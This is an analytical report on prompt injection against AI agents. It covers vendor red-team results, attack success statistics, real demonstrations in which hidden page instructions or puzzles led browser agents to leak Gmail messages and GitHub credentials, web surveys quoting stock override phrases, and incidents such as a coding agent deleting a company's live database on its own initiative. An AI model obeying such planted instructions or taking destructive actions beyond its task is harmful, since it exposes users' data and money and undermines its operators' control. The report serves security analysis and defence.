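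In another experiment, GPT-Red attacked a working product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and let it develop attacks on a simulated agent that closely matched the real one. Those attacks then worked on the real agent. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

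So a real attacker may not need to know the target's exact scenarios in advance, but would benefit greatly from a good copy of the target to practise on. A copy may be easy to get for a widely sold coding agent, which anyone can install and attack in private. It would be harder to get for an agent that a company has built for its own staff and connected to its own tools. Anthropic's argument that attackers don't know their target is therefore stronger for in-house agents than for widely sold ones.

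GPT-Red's attacks succeed much less often against OpenAI's newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that its indirect prompt injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks. The indirect rate fell to 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. These percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product, as TechRepublic notes about the Sol results.

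OpenAI's own test may also overstate its models' resistance, because OpenAI trains them to resist an automated attacker and then tests them with the same kind of attacker. A model could learn to resist that attacker's methods and remain vulnerable to others. The Gray Swan benchmark is an outside check. Between Sol and Astra, the attack success rate fell about threefold on the benchmark and about 18-fold in OpenAI's test. The two reductions aren't directly comparable, since the benchmark figures allow 15 attempts and OpenAI's are averages per attempt, but both tests show a large improvement.

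Success rates can vary greatly with the setting. In another OpenAI experiment, a browsing agent without internet access found a simulated message board with messages urging it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, far more often than the 3.77% average would suggest, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour. It classifies the experiment as a test of communication between agents, but the instructions came from outside content, as in a prompt injection.

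### When an older model answers

Fable 5.1's results in the Shade coding tests mostly come from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers when Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks a request. In the test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests it answered. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

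With the stronger Shade, every successful attack was again against Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests. This implies a success rate of about 89% against Opus 4.8 (56.87 ÷ 64). Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack each time.

These figures don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8. The filter selected requests that looked related to cybersecurity, which may have included the most effective injections. Shade also trained against earlier Claude models, so its attacks may work better on Opus 4.8 than on a newer model. To tell these explanations apart, Gray Swan would need to run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the filter off, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its filters on.

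In the browser test, Fable 5.1 handled most attempts itself, but the session switched to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts and to Opus 5 in 5%. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 were on Opus 4.8, eight on Fable 5.1 and one on Opus 5. That works out to success rates of about 17% for attempts that reached Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for those that stayed with Fable 5.1. The only attack that succeeded against auto mode, in the test of Fable 5, also came after a switch to Opus 4.8.

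On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, runs that switched to the older model, Opus 4.8, were no more vulnerable than the others. Most of the switches happened in coding scenarios, where the benchmark's attacks rarely worked, so this test could easily have missed a weakness in that model.

A filter meant to stop people from misusing a powerful model can therefore expose an innocent user to a model that is easier to hijack. The user's risk depends on every model that might answer, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. Fable 5.2 reduces the problem by blocking fewer requests. In early testing across Anthropic's products, it had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, though, and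 the overall drop in blocks doesn't measure how often injections trigger the filter.

### Why a smaller model can do better

Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate without safeguards of the four models in both coding tests and the browser test. Much of its advantage comes from requests that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in place of the model being tested. Sonnet 5 answered all its own requests in the test with the older version of Shade. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap between the two Fable models and the more robust Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

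But it can't explain all of Sonnet 5's advantage, because the stronger Shade also succeeded directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to hijack, because it is usually better at following complicated instructions, which could also help an attacker whose instructions it mistakes for the user's.

OpenAI's results also show no simple link between capability and resistance. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, slightly less often than against Sol. But both models score lower than Sol on OpenAI's benchmark for clinical work.

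Fable 5.1 was safer than Sonnet 5 in some settings. In computer use, 2.25% of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, about 30 times the rate for Fable 5.1. In coding with probes on, the stronger version of Shade also succeeded less often against Fable 5.1.

The safer thinking setting can differ between models. Against the stronger Shade, turning thinking off raised Sonnet 5's attack success rate without safeguards from 19.47% to 40.30%, but lowered Opus 5's from 90.93% to 84.94%. A company that switches models therefore needs to test the new one with the same tools, safeguards and thinking setting that its agent will use.

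### How the rates have changed since 2025

Measured attack success rates against browser agents have fallen since 2025, although Anthropic has also changed its tests. When the company began piloting its Claude for Chrome extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

In November 2025, Anthropic published results for an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 13.8% of the time without safeguards, 10.8% with the browser extension's original safeguards and 1.9% with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. The original safeguards lowered the rates only slightly, while the improved ones lowered them by more than switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 did.

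Computer use was much more vulnerable to attack in early 2026. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with thinking on and no safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in only 14% of the computer-use scenarios, with or without probes.

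In coding, by contrast, attack success rates rose. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any safeguards. Seven months later, the stronger Shade succeeded at least once in at least 36 of 40 coding scenarios against each Claude model tested. The scenarios may have differed, but better attackers are a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in the models. The September results support this, since changing only the attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%.

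A reassuring result can quickly become outdated, as happened with Opus 4.8. In July 2026, attacks on it in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts, which compares well with most rival models' rates in September. By then, when it was tested as the replacement for Fable 5.1, the stronger Shade attacks succeeded in almost nine out of ten requests. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing, with prompt injection among the largest gains in its agent safety tests. Opus 4.8's weaknesses still matter, however, because it answers some requests meant for newer models.

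### What each developer discloses

In February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that published success rates by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI has since published some of the same detail in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives Gray Swan results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts and the average rate in OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI still gives less detail than Anthropic. Its Gray Swan result combines coding, computer use and tool use into one attack success rate, which could hide a higher rate in one of them. Fable 5.1, for example, had an overall rate of 1.0% but a rate of 4.1% in computer use. OpenAI also reports the result only for Astra with safeguards enabled, so readers can't tell how much protection comes from the model and how much from the safeguards.

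OpenAI has also retired two older tests, one for connected apps and one for search and function calls, because recent models do so well on them that the results no longer distinguish between models. That is a good reason to replace a test, but readers lose a way to compare new models with old ones. Anthropic created a similar gap in comparisons by excluding models that competition participants had targeted.

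Google and Meta are harder to compare on this evidence. The 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash is a Gray Swan result reported by Anthropic, and it is unclear whether Gemini was tested alone or with the extra safeguards a public service may include. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure for a Meta model in its discussion of the benchmark.

Anthropic's disclosure is also incomplete. Its September card includes adaptive tests for coding and computer use but not for tool use, and it has no live bug bounty like the one in the Sonnet 5 card. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws, so it can turn up attacks that the company's own testers would not think of. The browser results compare using no safeguards with using both probes and the action classifier, so they don't show how much protection a company would keep if it could use only one of the two.

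## Why does a low success rate still matter?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, attacks on its browser agent succeeded 1.4% of the time with the newest safeguards on. Anthropic presented this as progress but added that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the true rate may have been slightly lower because the model that graded the attacks could mistake a failed attack for a success.

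Anthropic didn't support its judgement with a calculation. A small percentage could matter for four possible reasons, which are not equally strong: attackers can try many times, one message can reach many agents, a test can miss the attacks that work, and a single success can do serious damage.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives:

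chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1%, the attacker's chance of success is about 1% after 10 attempts, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. With p = 1%, it reaches 63% after 100. In general, an attacker who makes 1/p attempts has about a 63% chance of success when p is small. If the success rate falls tenfold, the attacker must therefore send about ten times as many messages to have the same chance of success, which takes little effort if software writes and sends them.

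The risk accumulates even when the attempts come from different attackers. If an agent encounters 50 unrelated injections in a year and each has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and real test results don't fit that assumption well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers jailbreaks and direct attacks as well as indirect injections. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. Anthropic's system card adds results for the Shade attacker with 200 attempts. The table compares the measured rates with the formula's predictions.

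| Test of Opus 4.5, no extra safeguards | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Coding, extended thinking on | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Coding, extended thinking off | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Computer use, extended thinking off | 0.71% | 200 | 76% | 28.6% |

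The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but its estimates are far too high for 100 or 200, probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If attacks had a 7.5% success rate per attempt in 63% of the benchmark's scenarios and never worked in the other 37%, the average for one attempt would be 4.7%. The attacker would break 34% of the scenarios after ten attempts at each, and almost exactly 63% after 100. These numbers closely match the measured ones, although the real scenarios probably don't divide so neatly.

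The same thing happens with any mixture of easy and hard scenarios. Extra successes in an easy scenario raise the average rate per attempt, but they don't break any new scenarios. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, its average over scenarios with different values of p is higher than its value at the average p, so more scenarios survive than the formula predicts.

This is only partly reassuring, because a company whose agent resembles one of the easy scenarios is at much higher risk than average, and an attacker who can choose targets will look for such companies. The single-attempt rate doesn't show how common the easy scenarios are. In the last two rows of the table, one attempt succeeded about 0.7% of the time in both tests, but 200 attempts broke 17.5% of the coding scenarios and 28.6% of the computer-use scenarios.

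A safeguard can also lower the success rate of a single attempt without stopping a persistent attacker. In computer use, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the single-attempt rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. The increase is probably noise, but there is no sign that the safeguards helped against an attacker who could try 200 times.

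The formula can also underestimate the risk, because a skilled attacker learns from failures. Anthropic expects that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will succeed more often than the attacks in its Opus 4.5 benchmarks did.

### One message, many agents

An attacker who gets only one try at each agent can still target many agents. If a million agents each receive a malicious email and have a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is 1,000. If each success costs the user $100, the total expected loss is $100,000.

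If the agents fail independently, the number hijacked is very predictable. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically falls from the average, is about 32 agents, so the total would almost always be between 900 and 1,100. An insurer could easily price this risk.

Now suppose that all the agents run the same model and respond to the email in the same way. There is a 0.1% chance that the attacker's wording works on all of them, and otherwise it works on none. The expected loss is still $100,000, but the worst case is a loss of $100 million in one day. Each user has a 0.1% chance of losing $100 in either case, but the difference matters to the company that sells the agent, to its insurer and to anyone who depends on many of these users at once.

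Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. They share a model but have different tools, tasks and inboxes. Even weak dependence has a large effect, though. For n agents with the same failure rate p and a correlation of r between any two of them, the standard deviation is:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

With a million agents and a correlation of 0.01 between failures, the standard deviation of the number of compromised agents is about 3,200. That is 100 times the figure for independent failures and three times the expected number of compromised agents. Nobody has published a measured correlation for deployed agents, so the example shows only how sensitive the standard deviation is to correlation.

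r is probably above zero. An average success rate of 0.1% can mean that most attacks never work while a few work often. OpenAI said that the email about employee records, which researchers reported to it in 2025, succeeded in 50% of tests when the user asked for detailed research on the day's emails about new employees. An attacker can test many versions in private and send only the best, so recipients face that version's success rate rather than the average across all the drafts.

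That 50% also shows a limit to the correlation, because it applied to one user request and the attack may have worked less often with others. A payload would have to work across different user requests and agent tools to succeed on nearly every agent.

A shared weakness is also easier to repair than a million separate ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained its browser agent against a new class of attacks found by its automated attacker, then gave the updated model to all users. OpenAI can do the same with attacks it observes in use. The worst case therefore depends on how many agents read a malicious message before the developer notices and responds. The developer has much less time to do so when agents read email automatically every few minutes than when they wait for their users to ask.

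### What a result of zero rules out

Some of the newest tests recorded no successful attacks. In Anthropic's browser test, which had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, all 1,100 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 failed with auto mode on. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare event may not occur in 1,100 attempts.

Statisticians estimate how high the rate could be with the "rule of three". If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

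95% upper bound after n failures and no successes = 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. With 1,100 attempts, the upper bound is 0.27% per attempt. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing zero successes would have been less than 5%.

The ten attempts in each scenario were not independent, since they shared a task, a page and a harmful goal. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, all in 10 scenarios. If they had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 26 scenarios. Ten failed attempts in one scenario therefore provide less evidence than ten failed attempts in ten different scenarios.

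Counting scenarios is safer than counting attempts. With no successes in 110 scenarios, the upper bound is 2.7%, ten times the bound from counting attempts. This calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent of each other but assumes nothing about the attempts within them. The 2.7% is an upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break in ten attempts. It also bounds the success rate per attempt, because the share of attempts that succeed can't be higher than the share of scenarios with at least one success. Even 2.7% could be too low if some of the 110 scenarios are close variants of one another.

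Neither bound covers new kinds of attack. The rule of three assumes that future attacks come from the same source as those in the test, but a criminal has no reason to use only that source. When Gray Swan switched to the stronger Shade in the coding test, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose far beyond the earlier result's margin of error.

Even a measured success rate of zero may not hold for the next model. In a November 2025 test of computer use, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the test was too easy for this model and planned to develop stronger attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6. The model had changed and the attacker may have too, so this doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 was vulnerable all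 along. But a company that had planned its upgrade assuming the rate would stay at zero would have badly underestimated the risk.

### When a lower rate comes with more permissions

Residual risk also depends on exposure and on how much harm each successful attack does. Suppose a company uses an agent to draft email replies. It then switches to a better model, on which attacks succeed one-fifth as often, and trusts the agent enough to let it pay invoices and later browse supplier websites. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

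| Agent | Injections met per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, drafts replies | 50 | 1% | $500 | $250 |
| New model, drafts replies | 50 | 0.2% | $500 | $50 |
| New model, also pays invoices | 50 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| New model, also browses | 200 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $8,000 |

If the company changes only the model, its expected loss falls from $250 to $50. If it also grants the new permissions, the expected loss rises to $8,000, even though each injection is much less likely to work. The success rate would have to fall to about 0.006%, or 1/160 of the old model's rate, to bring the loss back to $250. The company might still be right to accept the higher loss, for instance if the agent saves it $50,000 of work a year.

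Developers expand access when their measurements improve. Anthropic said that the results for Opus 4.5 informed its decision to move its Chrome extension from a research preview to a beta open to everyone on its Max plan. It also hopes that agents will eventually handle high-value tasks without significant risk from prompt injection. Both plans are reasonable, but they increase exposure and the harm each successful attack could do, so the success rate has to keep falling to hold the total risk steady.

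This reason to take a low success rate seriously holds in the widest range of cases. It doesn't require a persistent attacker or correlated failures, and it applies to a single user with a single agent.

### Reasons to think the risk is smaller

The repeated-attempts formula assumes that an attacker can keep trying without consequences. Anthropic calls the conditions of its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" partly for this reason. OpenAI's automated attacker can also read the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

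Detection can make a large difference. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of exposing the attacker, who then has to stop for good. An attacker with no other limit on attempts eventually succeeds with probability:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

An attacker who is never detected and can keep trying will eventually succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of being detected, which ends the attack, the attacker's overall chance of success is 9%. With a 10% chance of detection, it is 1%. A probe that reports suspicious content to a security team could therefore provide much more protection than its effect on a single attempt suggests.

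Detection protects in-house agents more than widely sold ones, because an attacker can practise on a widely sold agent without being observed. The argument also assumes that the defender can identify and block the attacker, but the attacker may switch to a new email address.

A few attacks succeeded in the Gray Swan benchmark, which tests for irreversible actions such as deleting data or sending money. If successful attacks outside of testing do as little damage as the low-severity ones in Anthropic's September browser test, even a success rate of several percent might be tolerable. But a developer can't know how much harm a successful attack would do in a customer's system without knowing what the customer has connected to the agent.

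Progress has also been fast. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers given 100 attempts broke Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because several Claude releases in a row had scored at or near the maximum.

### How people compare

An agent that falls for 1% of prompt injection attacks might still be safer than the person who would otherwise read the email. The closest human equivalent to prompt injection is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into clicking a link or giving away a password.

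Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each month, the centre sent every employee one of ten fake phishing emails and recorded who clicked the link. It had set its mail system to let the emails through, so the click rates are closer to the success rate of prompt injection against an agent without safeguards than to the rate against a protected product.

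The median click rate was about 10%, but rates varied widely between emails. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of its recipients, and one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Christian Dameff, one of the researchers, later wrote on a slide in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (2025), "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" This applies equally to tests of agents.

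Repeated attempts also worked on people. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. Employees received about 7.5 emails each on average and clicked on 12.7% of them. At that rate, the formula for independent attempts predicts that 64% would have clicked at least once. As with Opus 4.5, the prediction is too high, probably because some people are more careful than others.

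On these numbers, the best current agents appear to do better than people. One ordinary phishing email fooled about one employee in ten, while 15 attempts chosen from attacks known to transfer well succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time. Training also helps models far more than it helps people. Ho and colleagues found that employees with phishing training clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than those without it. In Anthropic's July browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5.

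However, the comparison favours the agents in one important way, because the hospital study counted a click as a failure, whereas most tests of agents count only a completed harmful action. Someone who clicks a link can still become suspicious before typing in a password, so the share of employees who would have lost data is lower than 10%, by an unknown amount.

People also differ from one another more than copies of a model do. The most effective email in the study fooled fewer than a third of its recipients, while the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in most of its attempts against some Claude models. An agent can also add to the human risk rather than replace it, because an attacker can try to fool either the agent or a user who still reads the same inbox.

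Organisations manage the risk of employees being deceived partly by limiting what those employees can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so its software caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a human would need in its position. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person could, but notes that using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

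### Can the problem be solved?

In July 2026, The Decoder wrote that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection for browser agents, based on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. By the rule of three, an attacker might still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Auto mode may explain more of the low success rate than Opus 5 does. In the same test, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking on succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.08% with auto mode, which is one success in 1,290 attempts. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero. So the safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks even when the model behind them was easy to hijack. This is impressive, but the test doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who had practised on them.

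OpenAI had been more pessimistic the previous December, writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It still expected to reduce the risk substantially by finding attacks early and making them more expensive. OpenAI and The Decoder partly use different standards. A developer could reduce successful attacks to a level that most customers accept, as banks do with card fraud, without being able to guarantee that the next attack will fail.

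The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a stronger claim a few days after the release of Opus 5. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) says that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The published results support the point about specific cases. Impossibility is harder to establish, and one reader objected that the paper Schneier linked as evidence concerns jailbreaks and doesn't prove that prevention is impossible. The reader accepted that current models might always be confusable to some extent but thought a different architecture could avoid this.

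Another reader, Clive Robinson, defended the claim by arguing that two parties who share knowledge an observer lacks can always exchange messages the observer can't recognise. An attacker could therefore write an instruction that the model understands and a filter misses. This is a good argument against relying on a perfect filter, but it doesn't show that the model must obey an instruction it understands, or that software outside the model must carry out the resulting action.

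## Do attacks on real products match the published rates?

Researchers have made commercial AI browsers leak private emails and login credentials, including browsers from companies whose models do well in published tests. These demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but they don't show how often it works or whether criminals use it. Surveys of live websites show what people are attempting, which is mostly crude. Only confirmed losses show actual harm, and news reports often attribute losses to AI when no prompt injection was involved.

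### Demonstrations by researchers

In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack it calls BioShocking. The researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that worked out the rules learned that the game allowed behaviour it would normally consider incorrect. The puzzle then required the agent to open another address on the site and copy some text. The user was logged in to GitHub, and the address redirected to a private repository there, where the researchers had placed test credentials. The agent copied the credentials and gave them to the attacker as part of the game.

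The user had to open the page and ask the agent to play. The attack worked on all six products that LayerX lists: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. LayerX doesn't give their version numbers, the models they ran or the number of attempts.

LayerX reported the flaw to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the smaller companies that make Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. OpenAI fixed it. LayerX lists Anthropic's patch as failed and its own report to Perplexity as "closed / ignored". The three smaller companies did not respond.

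Perplexity had already paid for a security audit of its Comet browser. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the tests, which the security firm Trail of Bits ran in April 2025, before Comet's launch. To trigger the attack, the user only had to ask the assistant to summarise a page that the testers controlled. Trail of Bits built five versions, and each sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. In one, the page was disguised as an abuse check and told the agent to copy text from a second address, which redirected to Gmail. In another, a fake user message gave the site permission to receive personal information, and a second page used that permission. Perplexity's head of security said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

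One version of the attack worked only because its fake system warning contained three spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent. If they had tried only the corrected text, they might have concluded that the agent could resist this kind of attack.

The fixes did not protect Comet from similar attacks. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated one on the released version of Comet in August 2025 and described it in *Agentic Browser Security*. The researchers hid an injection behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user clicked to summarise the page, the assistant read instructions to look up the user's email address, request a one-time login code and open Gmail. LayerX reported its own attack to Perplexity two months later.

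### Injections on live websites

To find out how common injections are on the web, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for almost 4,000 stock phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. They also searched two services that scan internet-connected machines. In total, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

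In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 pages contained an injection, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen Common Crawl pages a month would encounter an injection about once every ten years. The whole collection contained only 13 attempts to steal data.

Most of the injections were meant to disrupt AI systems or keep them away. Khodayari and colleagues classed 8,894 as disruption, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI filling in a form to include a particular word. In addition, 1,500 promoted a product, source or job candidate. Some injections had several purposes. Because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, a simple filter could catch most of them.

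About 80% of the injections in the survey were in material published by the site's own operator. Developers' tests usually assume that an outsider has planted text on a site the user trusts, so most of the injections the survey counted were of a different kind from those developers usually test.

In April 2026, Google reported a similar mixture from a scan of Common Crawl. It searched for suspicious phrases, used its Gemini model to classify them, and had people check the results. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. It found few attempts at data theft, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the size of the problem is unclear.

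In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases from its own monitoring, including hidden instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Of all the injections it detected, 14.2% were meant to destroy data. The nearest category in the Common Crawl survey, commands such as deleting a database, made up about 1%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it examined or how it selected them. Its monitoring may pick up a larger share of malicious sites than a general archive does, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary agent would meet such an attack.

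One of Unit 42's cases was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 injections meant to make an AI ad checker approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed ad checker.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether live injections could work at all by asking 13 models to summarize 100 pages that contained them, each presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), while small open models did so in 8% of runs where they received the page as plain text, which removes the markup that can reveal that a passage was hidden. In six runs, a model identified the injection as malicious but still followed it.

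These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in system cards, because many of the injections were meant only to produce strange output and the models' only task was to write a summary. But they suggest that ordinary injections on the web are much weaker than the attacks in developers' hardest tests.

Surveys that search for stock phrases probably miss the most effective attacks, however. OpenAI found that these resemble ordinary business messages, which needn't contain any suspicious phrase. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, such as an inbox.

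Attackers can also influence which pages agents find. Two campaigns discovered by the security company Zscaler, including the "license fee" scam, pushed their pages up search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Established companies can also inject prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

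### Confirmed losses

The May 2026 theft from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok clearly involved prompt injection. In several more costly incidents, an AI tool was involved but the published accounts don't describe an injection.

| Incident | Harm | Role of AI | Injection reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-linked wallet | About $200,000 taken; 80% reportedly returned | Chatbot's reply triggered a transfer | Yes |
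| PocketOS | Live database deleted, later recovered | Coding agent acted on its own initiative | No |
| Coldcard wallets | More than $100 million in bitcoin stolen | Code review missed a flaw | No |
| Binance | About $6.3 billion stolen; $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted | Attackers used an internal AI tool | No |

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is the easiest to misclassify. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's first incident report. In June, attackers compromised an engineer's computer with a tampered installer and learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they used a fake job interview to trick another employee into downloading malware. On 20 October, they used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. Nine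 days later, they used stolen credentials to run the script that launched the theft.

Binance blamed "compromised internal AI tooling" among other causes, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, but these accounts don't explain how the attackers got the tool to act. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have been able to give the tool commands directly, without hiding instructions in text it would read. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports that security executive Ori Segal called the use of Binance's own AI tool a new element and said the other steps didn't require a language model. On this evidence, the theft should count as an attack involving an AI tool, but not as a confirmed prompt injection.

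The other two cases are clearer. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how a coding agent working for the software firm PocketOS ran into a credential problem during a routine task, guessed at a solution, and deleted the company's live database and backups. No attacker was involved. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how AI tools that Coinkite used to review the software for its Coldcard wallet missed a flaw that thieves later exploited.

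That last entry, which describes a theft with no reported injection, comes from the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The same monitor includes the OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), about LayerX's controlled demonstration of an injection, which caused no reported theft. It would be wrong to count either entry as a loss from prompt injection.

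The number of confirmed cases could still be far below the actual number, because a victim who finds a fraudulent payment may not be able to trace it to a web page the agent read weeks earlier.

### How a product can fail when its model scores near zero

Some demonstrations involve older products than the tests they appear to contradict. LayerX reported its attack to vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, but the Anthropic browser tests in which no attacks succeeded date from July and September 2026. The successful attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension is also consistent with the 1.4% success rate the company reported in November 2025.

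Products have continued to fail since then. Constantin (2026, *AI agent security*) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was one of the targets. But a product may use a different model or different safeguards from those tested in a published result, so comparing the two requires knowing the exact configuration of each.

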